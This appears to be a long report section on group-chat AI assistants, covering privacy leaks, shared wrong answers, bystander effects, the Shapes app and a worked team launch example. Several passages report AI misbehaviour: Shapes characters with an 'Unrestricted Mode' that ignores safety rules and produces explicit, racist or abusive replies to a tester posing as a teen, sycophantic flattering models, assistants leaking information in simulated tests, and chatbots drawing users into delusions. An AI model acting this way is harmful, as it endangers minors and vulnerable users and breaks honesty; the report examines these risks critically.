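Ana will get used to confiding in Ben only if she writes in the group chat about what is really troubling her. A shared assistant can't protect people who never invite anyone or affect the conversations they choose to have alone with an AI.

### What people keep to themselves

Axios reported in 2025 that most users preferred to talk to AI one-on-one, but it gave no figure or source. OpenAI and Microsoft published no usage figures when they retired their group features, so outsiders cannot tell how many people used the features or what they discussed.

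More is known about private use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, reports that most conversations are about everyday tasks. In the accompanying working paper, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to more than 300 million a week.

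Teenagers often take personal matters to an AI. In a 2025 survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about technology, 72% had tried an AI companion, and a third of those users had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) gives the example of a girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a problem with a friend. A group chat would not help her much, because her friends are asleep and the problem involves one of them.

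People also hold back when they think someone is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer. Participants who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to reveal personal things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), a research review by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, found that young people admitted less when a parent was present, but a spouse's presence made little consistent difference. A teenager in a family chat would therefore probably save the important questions for later, while a couple might share an assistant without hiding much from it.

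Some people have nobody to invite to a group chat. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they had no close friends. These people have the most to gain from company, but a product that relies on users inviting their own friends will not reach them.

Everyone else still has a private assistant on the same phone. *The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes young adults who consult chatbots about dating, texts and even face-to-face conversations. If Ben objects to the café in the group chat, Ana could ask her own assistant how to answer him and paste its reply into the chat.

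OpenAI's newer features make this easier. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), people can now edit a shared document "with each person using their own ChatGPT". Colleagues see the document but not each other's conversations with the assistant. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide chosen conversations behind a PIN.

Friends can miss a serious problem even when they know about the AI. Michigan Public (2026) describes James, who became convinced he had to rescue his chatbot. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how absorbed he had become. They found out when he sent them a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, who had been through something similar. James later joined a support group that Brooks helped found, and both men now moderate it.

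In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, by contrast, friends noticed quickly. The writer sent paranoid texts to a few people and bizarre statements to a group chat, and several of them called. The writer's own messages alerted them, so a group chat without AI was enough. A shared assistant might have shown James's friends what he was being drawn into, but only if he had moved his project into the shared chat.

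### The Shapes app

The Shapes app tries to help people who have nobody to invite to a group chat. Users choose their interests when they sign up, and the app recommends group chats where they can talk to strangers and to AI characters, which the company also calls Shapes. In April 2026, Shapes.inc announced $8 million in funding and called the app "the antidote" to AI psychosis.

Anushk Mittal and Noorie Dhingra, the founders of Shapes, argue that private conversations with an AI isolate people. In a TechCrunch interview reproduced in PoweredbyAI's *Meet Shapes, the app bringing humans and AI into the same group* (2026), Mittal said that AI belongs in group chats because "our lives run on group chats". The founders also think many group chats die because nobody wants to write first, so their AI characters start conversations, choose whom to message, and always reply.

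That theory plausibly explains why chats go quiet, but not why a delusion would fade in a chat full of strangers and characters. The strangers may never have met the person with the delusion, so they would not notice a change in them. Users had created three million characters by April, more than seven for each monthly user, so characters could easily outnumber people in a chat.

Shapes.inc published some figures with its announcement. It had over 400,000 monthly users, most of them aged 13 to 30, who spent more than 13 million minutes in the app in March. "Thousands" spent two to four hours a day there. If the total was close to 13 million, the average user spent about half an hour in the app over the whole month:

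*13,000,000 minutes ÷ 400,000 users ≈ 33 minutes each*

Using Shapes for two hours a day adds up to 3,720 minutes over a 31-day month, so at most about 3,500 people could have done so. If 2,000 did, they accounted for 57% of all the time spent in the app, and everyone else averaged 14 minutes for the month. Most users therefore barely used Shapes, while a small number used it very heavily. OpenAI's study of real conversations similarly found that emotional use was concentrated among a few people.

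In the same announcement, the company described AI psychosis as a state in which "users spend extreme amounts of time interacting with AI". By that description, two to four hours a day looks more like a symptom than a sign that the app helps. But time is a poor measure of dependence, and users spent some of those hours talking to people. Mittal also told TechCrunch that the app is for people who are "obsessively online". Such people might spend at least as long in a private companion app. The figures don't show whether the app helps or harms its users, because the company did not compare them with similar people who talk to AI alone, or report how many in either group developed delusions.

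Not everyone on Shapes uses it in a group, either. Its App Store listing invites people to talk to "AI, people, or both", and suggests that anyone tired of talking to people can watch the characters talk to each other. The listing also promises "validation, comfort, positivity", so the company probably isn't trying to stop its characters from flattering users.

Independent information is thin and mostly unfavourable:

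- **Size.** AppGoblin's *shapes inc* estimated in early 2026 that the Android app had about 5,400 monthly users. AppGoblin put the iPhone app at about 780. These are outside estimates and leave out people who use Shapes in a web browser, which could account for much of the gap between them and the company's 400,000.
- **Safety for teenagers.** Truth in Advertising's *Shapes, Inc* describes a test by this American consumer group, whose tester posed as a 15-year-old. While creating a character, the tester could choose an "Unrestricted Mode" that told it to ignore all safety rules. The group also found characters that were eager to produce explicit content or responded with racism or abuse. Shapes did not answer its request for comment.
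- **Attachment.** Shapes characters used to live on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where whole communities shared them. Discord banned them in May 2025, more than 100,000 in all according to GamingHQ's *Discord Bans 100,000+ AI Bots from Shapes.inc After Major Policy Violations* (2025). The petition *Urge Discord to Reinstate Shapes Inc* mourned a "beloved companion" and a "digital home".

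Petitions attract the keenest users, some of whom may have missed the community more than the characters. Still, the word "companion" suggests that people can become attached to an AI they share with others. Truth in Advertising's test matters more for anyone responsible for teenagers, who can pick up bad behaviour from each other even when no AI character joins in.

### Private information

When OpenAI offered group chats, adding someone to an existing ChatGPT conversation copied it into a new group. If Ana had spent an evening asking ChatGPT about her debts, then added her friends Ben and Carla to the conversation to discuss the café, they could have read about the debts. Anyone in the group could also pass the invitation link to someone else.

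The assistant can leak information too, as some models did in the simulated office tests. OpenAI kept personal memory out of group chats, which removes one source of leaks, but the assistant could still leak what people have already typed.

Members who never wanted an AI in the chat also face privacy risks. TechIssuesToday reproduced an email in which Discord accused Shapes of enabling unauthorised use of data, including messages used to train AI models. Shapes replied that "it never happened". If Discord was right, the messages could have included those of people who were only talking to friends in a channel where someone else had installed an AI character.

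Private chats are not safe from companies either. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories. Group mode carries the same risk, and other members also learn what a user shares, as Carla did with the debts.

### A verdict against one member

In a real quarrel, one member could use a ruling from OpenAI's "impartial referee" against another. If Mia asks the shared assistant whether Jonas owes her the internet money and it says yes, she can then quote a written judgement that everyone in the flat has read. Lea might have sided with Jonas against Mia, but she may be less willing to side with him against an apparently neutral machine.

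The best evidence that this could happen comes from the COMPAS group that let the algorithm settle a disagreement, though its members were strangers judging a defendant rather than friends judging each other. The risk is greater when the assistant sides with whoever sounds confident or has authority. Existing tests of shared assistants hardly measure this tendency. OpenAI's group chats also let members remove anyone except the group's creator, so a majority could have removed someone it had just blamed.

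However, Mia can already do something worse with a private assistant, which is to get a favourable verdict on a one-sided account and send Jonas a screenshot of the answer without the question. In a shared chat he would see both. Group mode is probably fairer to Jonas if he is there and willing to speak, and less fair if he is outnumbered.

### One wrong answer for everyone

When friends each ask ChatGPT privately and get different answers, they know that at least one is wrong. They lose that warning if they all read the same answer.

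Suppose an assistant gets a question about visas wrong 20% of the time, and three friends who are planning a trip all need the answer. In a shared chat, there is a 20% chance that all three are misled. If they ask separately and their errors are independent, the chance falls to less than 1%:

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

The average number of people misled is 0.6 in both cases, but the shared chat makes it more likely that nobody has the right answer.

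But errors are rarely independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two different models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Three copies of one model would presumably agree even more often. If half of the assistant's errors are the same for everybody who asks, the chance that all three friends are misled is about 10% even when they ask separately. Group mode then doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by 25.

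Corrections also reach everyone in a shared chat. If Ben has been to the country and knows the rule, one message from him corrects the mistake for the whole group. In a private chat, he would correct only the answer he had received.

### Nobody checks

Carla may not look up the visa rule because she assumes Ben has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

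Patrick Markey found that people who asked for help in 400 online chat groups waited longer to get it when more people were present (*Bystander Intervention in Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2000). The delay almost disappeared when they asked a particular person by name.

But five people who each feel less responsible may still do as much between them as one person who feels fully responsible. If the students in Darley and Latané's experiment had really been listening together and had acted independently, the chance that at least one went for help would have been:

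*two listeners: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%*

*five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%*

Both are almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. So having more listeners barely changed the victim's chance of getting help, though each listener became less likely to help.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found the same with automated advice. People monitored a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had failed to flag, and as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. The aid was much simpler than a modern assistant and the participants were not friends, but this is the most direct evidence on whether two people check a machine better than one. A group that wants the benefit of a second person would have to name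 someone to do the checking.

### Replies that friends would have written

If the assistant has already comforted Ana at length by the time Ben opens the chat, he may just add a heart. Ana then gets less support from him than she would have without the assistant, though nothing has visibly gone wrong. That could matter if, as the study of first-year students suggests, messages from a person relieve loneliness better than messages from an AI.

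According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*, members of a Discord group for gay gamers voted to confine Claude to its own channel, but a moderator who was also an Anthropic executive overruled them. Members told 404 Media that their once lively community had become a ghost town, and they blamed both the chatbot and the moderator's behaviour. The case does not show which of the two drove people away, because members may have left simply because their vote was ignored.

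Shapes would say that without a reply from an AI, people often get no reply at all. Some research supports the idea that an AI can get people talking. Zhang, Sun and An (2025), in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, followed 22 design students in Shenzhen through three classroom debates in which each team of five shared a laptop running ChatGPT. The assistant eased social anxiety and helped students communicate, but some came to depend on it for their thinking, even with teammates beside them. Every team had ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how much of either change the assistant caused.

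Shapes.inc quoted Mittal as saying that the average user makes five or more friends after 20 minutes in public chats. In the App Store, Shapes says it takes an hour. The company does not explain in either place what counts as a friend or whether the friendships last.

### How each risk changes

The table compares group mode with private use of a similar assistant. It also includes the risks that group mode is supposed to reduce.

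| Risk | In group mode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model flatters users | Unknown | Only indirect tests, on single users and simulated colleagues |
| People follow wrong advice | Higher in some groups | COMPAS groups followed it in 68% of cases and individuals in 53%; a small study in which people answered first found the opposite |
| Views become more extreme | Higher among people who already agree | Decades of research on discussion, mostly without AI |
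| People become emotionally dependent | Unknown | No trial; a few very heavy users on Shapes |
| Friends learn private information | Higher | Every member can read the chat, and people disclose less as a result |
| Companies use or sell private information | Unchanged for users, higher for members who did not want an AI | Discord's disputed accusation against Shapes; the reported bid for Character.AI's chat histories |
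| A member uses the AI's verdict against another | Unknown | One exchange among COMPAS participants; private screenshots may be worse |
| Everyone gets the same wrong answer | Higher | Arithmetic, softened by the tendency of models to repeat errors |
| Nobody checks the answer | About the same | Pairs and individuals missed as many errors in a simulated flight |
| The AI takes over friends' replies | Unknown | One Discord community, where a disputed decision may explain the departures |

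## How to set up a shared assistant

A team leader or designer can reduce some of these risks through how they set up the assistant. No experiment has tested all of these setup choices together. The available studies changed one or two at a time, mostly among strangers who met once.

Suppose Nadia manages a team of four at a company that makes booking software for dental clinics, and she wants to launch its new version on 1 March. Omar, an engineer, knows that the new version loses appointments when a clinic imports more than 5,000 patient records. Grace, who runs customer support, knows that three of the eight clinics in the pilot have gone back to the old version. Felix, in sales, knows that the largest customer would happily wait until May. None of them has told the others, and Nadia writes their performance reviews.

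### Who is in the group

A useful member knows something the others don't, or would suffer if the plan failed. Grace meets both conditions because her staff would take the angry calls. Three salespeople who already favor the launch would probably become more enthusiastic after discussing it, as like-minded groups did in the experiment on AI-guided reflection. If nobody on the team doubts the launch, Nadia could invite someone from another department whose performance review she doesn't write. That takes more time, and the guest will be able to read everything in the chat.

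Nadia could also ask the question and then stay out of the chat until the other three have written what they know. She would miss some of the discussion, but Omar could report the import fault without appearing to contradict her.

### Whether people record a judgement first

Each member can write down a private judgement before the assistant or Nadia says anything. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when they read the summary first, and much less when they had already read the reviews.

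People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In a statistical model of 560 final estimates, the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Pathologists moved towards the AI's suggestion whether it improved their estimate or made it worse.

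The drawback is that people may cling to what they wrote, as groups sometimes did when they settled on an answer before seeing a chatbot's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after controlling for who was right. Nadia is the most confident person on her team, so she may be the least likely to change her mind. Also writing down which facts would change it could help, though none of these studies tested that.

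### Whether the AI gives answers or only facilitates

Some groups that judged defendants with COMPAS used its prediction to end an argument. A facilitator doesn't give the group a prediction to use this way. To test whether facilitators help, researchers often use the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985.

In a hidden-profile task, a group must choose the best of several options. Everyone knows some of the facts, and each member also has a few that nobody else has. The designers divide the facts so that most or all members first prefer a wrong option, and the best one stands out only when they combine what they know. Groups often fail, partly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knew. Nadia's team has a hidden profile too, since each person's fact looks like a minor problem on its own.

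In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, José Córdova and colleagues gave such a task to 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to hire one of three professors, A, B or C. Each professor was rated average, good or exceptional on ten qualities, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the ratings for four qualities, and each member saw two more that the others did not.

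| Exceptional ratings visible to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group, if it shares everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The groups talked by text for at least five minutes, then everyone voted separately. A group succeeded only if all three members chose A, which earned each of them a bonus of $1.50.

The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions: no AI, an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or a separate AI facilitator for each member, whose messages only that member could see. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how much it would help to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue for a rival candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote a message of up to 75 words. It saw only the candidate ratings that members mentioned, so it didn't know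 who the best candidate was.

| | No AI | AI writes to each member privately | AI writes to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the right candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Facts about A, known to one member, that came out (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages agreeing with a choice, compared with no AI | | 57% more | 59% more |

Both kinds of facilitation significantly raised the success rate. Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed significantly more private facts than unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators did not, though the difference between the two kinds of facilitation could be due to chance.

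The experiment shows that an AI can help a group without telling it what to choose, but not that sharing an AI is better than using one privately. Everyone decided in a group of three, so nobody used a chatbot alone. The private and shared arrangements differed only in who could read the facilitator's messages, and groups were equally accurate in both. No group had an AI that recommended a candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how much better or worse that would have been.

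Some of the gain may have come from agreement rather than knowledge, because only unanimous groups could succeed and anything that made people agree raised the score. In 11 of the groups with a facilitator, no member had seen or heard enough evidence to prefer A, yet six of those groups voted for it. Without a facilitator, one of eight such groups did. These samples are small, but in Nadia's team extra agreement would probably favour the launch, whether or not the facts supported it.

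The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which member had information about teaching, which about funding and so on, so it could direct questions to the right person. A workplace assistant may not have such a list, but Nadia can give hers similar information by telling it what each colleague works on.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. Alsobay and Rothschild asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, with instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups with a human facilitator, who was another untrained participant, chose it 30%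 of the time.

Most groups with the AI had heard enough to choose the best city. If they had simply added up the good and bad points that members mentioned, 63% would have chosen it. Many stayed with their first favourite instead.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, which wrote when it judged that a message would help and sometimes argued the other side. Their participants also began with three different favourites, whereas all five members of each group choosing a city had facts that favoured the same wrong city. Nadia's team is more like the groups choosing a city if she has already praised the launch to everyone. Somebody then has to argue that Grace's fact matters, as well as getting it into the chat.

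### An AI that argues the other side

Committees have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whether or not that person believes the arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often do this badly when they don't believe what they are saying. It also describes an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions in some conditions. An AI doesn't risk losing a salary or friendships by objecting, but the group can also ignore it without consequences.

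In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a shared assistant in 12 groups of four Koreans. In each group, three members played senior colleagues and one played a junior. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received part of the payment. Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. After every eight messages, the assistant posted a counterargument to the majority view, usually as a question.

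Juniors' average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 7, and seniors' rose slightly too. Juniors also felt better about the outcome. Psychological safety, which here means how free people felt to disagree, did not change significantly.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a feature meant to protect the junior member. In 12 further groups, the junior member could privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which ones came from a person.

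| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI posts its own counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Having the AI pass on the junior's objections anonymously backfired. The seniors often dismissed whatever the AI posted, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt the junior much when the message was the AI's own, but when the AI was relaying the junior's idea, the junior had to watch colleagues ignore it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. Across all the groups, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

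Only 12 juniors used the private channel. The psychological safety score in the middle column matches the one from the 2025 experiment to two decimal places, so the 2026 paper may include the same 12 groups and not be an independent replication. The tasks had no right answer, so neither experiment shows that an AI devil's advocate improved a decision.

For Nadia's team, the evidence favours an assistant that raises its own objections over one that passes on Grace's anonymously. Lee and colleagues suggest posting a question when a group agrees quickly, and requiring each member to reply briefly before a vote so that people can't scroll past it. This means more reading and some irritation. The objections will also slow down a good launch, since dissent can make people less willing to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice.

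### Whether the AI speaks to everyone or to each person

In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) had twenty computer science students each solve programming problems alone with an AI, in a pair that shared one AI, and in a pair where each person had their own.

| | Alone with an AI | Pair, one shared AI | Pair, an AI each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
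| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (1 to 7) | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Found the AI disruptive (1 to 7) | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |

Students working in pairs copied far less code from the AI than students working alone, whether or not the pair shared the AI. Sharing it affected how responsible students felt, and some said they were more careful because a partner could see what they asked. This supports the idea that colleagues can act as a check on each other's use of AI. But the experiment did not count how many wrong suggestions students followed, and copying good code is not a mistake. The figure for students working alone is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 4% to 67%. One pair who had hardly talked to each other took 56% of their code from the AI.

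In the hiring experiment, people preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight questions, and some disliked the idea that teammates were getting different messages. Private messages did have one advantage, because groups that received them repeated facts already known to every member only about half as often as groups without AI. Córdova and colleagues also cite earlier research in which private nudges to quiet members worked better than public ones.

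It is reasonable to have the assistant post facts, summaries and objections where everyone can see them, and use private messages only for reminders. If a team is discussing a launch, for example, the assistant could privately remind a member that she hasn't mentioned the pilot yet. But it should share any argument for the launch with the whole team, so that others can correct it.

### What the AI remembers

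A shared assistant is best set up without personal memory, which can expose private information and made several models more sycophantic in tests on single users. The assistant will then have less information about how each person likes to work, but that matters little when a group is discussing whether to launch.

Team memory is harder to leave out. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that worked in more than 20 real teams at a large technology company for five months. Each team's assistant had its own memory, and an administrator chose which folders it could open. The assistant could not use private chats in the group, and anyone could tag a message or document to stop the assistant from reading it. Even so, interviews with 17 users showed that the assistant struggled with the unwritten rules of how each team worked.

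The assistant's memory could also bias it in Nadia's favour without her intending it. If the shared folder contains her launch plan, her slides and two months of cheerful messages, the assistant may treat the launch as settled and offer help with the press release. She could start a new thread with the pilot data and bug reports, but not her slides.

### How many AIs, and what to call them

One assistant is enough for most groups. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which teams with an AI for each member did no better than teams that shared one. Teams did best when one or a few members used the AI in depth. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a panel of five AIs did not improve people's accuracy on cases where the AIs split three to two.

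If a team uses several AIs, members need to know whether they are independent. Lee and Lee recommend showing whether the AIs share memory or sources, and pointing out when they are repeating the same evidence. If three assistants have all drawn on Nadia's slides, their answers amount to one opinion, even when the wording differs.

Hiding that a participant is an AI seems to have little benefit. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes two experiments in which a bot watched small groups discuss AI in healthcare and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. In the second experiment, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot came up with an average of 15.4 different arguments, compared with 16.6 in groups with a bot called "Alex (AI Moderator)" and 17.4 in groups with one called "Alex (Moderator)". The difference between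 the two labels was not significant.

The bot did not make people contribute more equally, and with most versions of it in the second experiment, people felt that the discussion represented different views less well. Designers should not assume that more arguments will make members feel heard. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, giving AIs human names, faces and a chatty tone didn't affect accuracy on average, although people found these AIs more useful in some tasks. A plain label such as "AI assistant" is safer for a team worried about attachment.

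### What happens in private afterwards

When the group chat ends, everyone still has a private assistant. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) offers, as a hypothesis to test, that private AI sessions could change how well a team's members agree. For example, Nadia could go home unconvinced, ask her own assistant for the strongest case for 1 March, and arrive the next day with a polished memo that nobody has time to answer.

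The group can require anyone who shares AI-written material to post the prompt too. If Omar sees that the prompt for a memo was "Write the best case for launching in March," he knows the memo was written to argue one side. People who don't want colleagues to see their prompts can put the argument in their own words instead. This rule is lighter than a ban on private AI use, which would be hard to enforce and would stop people getting useful help. The group can also agree to reopen the decision only for a new fact.

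### A launch decision from start to finish

Nadia first replaces "Are we ready to launch?" with a question they can check later: "If the new version launches on 1 March, how likely is it that at least 80% of clinics will still be using it three months later?" Everyone answers privately on a form that hides the results until all four have replied. Nadia says 85%, Felix 75%, Omar 40% and Grace 30%. Even before they discuss it, the gap shows that somebody knows something the others don't.

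The team then works through the steps below, with Nadia out of the chat until the fourth.

| Step | Likely failure | Warning sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nadia asks the question without giving her view | She gives it away, and the others adapt | Her first message says how excited she is, and the replies repeat her phrases |
| 2. Everyone submits a private estimate | People discuss their estimates before submitting them | "What is everyone putting?" |
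| 3. The assistant asks each person for a fact the others may not have | People repeat what everyone knows | Two messages say the pilot "went well", and none says how many clinics stayed |
| 4. The assistant lists the facts, with the name of whoever supplied each one | It softens the bad news | "Some clinics had teething problems", when Grace wrote that three of eight had left |
| 5. The assistant argues against the launch, and everyone replies, Nadia last | The team ignores it | A thumbs-up, then a vote, with no mention of the lost appointments |
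| 6. Omar checks the import fault | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked | "I'm sure engineering is on it" |
| 7. Everyone submits a second private estimate, then Nadia decides | The assistant's opinion settles the matter | "Let's just ask the AI" |
| 8. The next day, the team looks at anything new | A private chat reopens the decision | A long, fluent memo with no new facts and no sign of what its author asked for |

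Suppose the steps go well. Grace reports the three clinics, and Omar finds that all three had imported more than 5,000 records. Felix then mentions that the largest customer can wait until May. Each fact had seemed minor to the person who knew it, but together they suggest that the software works for small clinics and fails for large ones. The second estimates for a full launch are 45%, 40%, 25% and 25%. Nadia decides to launch for small clinics on 1 March and delay the launch for the others until Omar has fixed the import.

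The assistant helped mainly by asking Grace a direct question and keeping her number in the summary. A colleague with a checklist could have done both. An assistant is more useful when no one has time to do this, or when no one wants to challenge Nadia.

The steps can also appear to work when they haven't, because people may agree without being persuaded. If all four second estimates had come back at 80%, Nadia would have needed to look for the message that changed Grace's mind. A new fact in the transcript, such as all three clinics asking to come back, would have been a good reason for the change. If Grace had seen only encouraging messages from Nadia, Felix and the assistant, she probably gave in.
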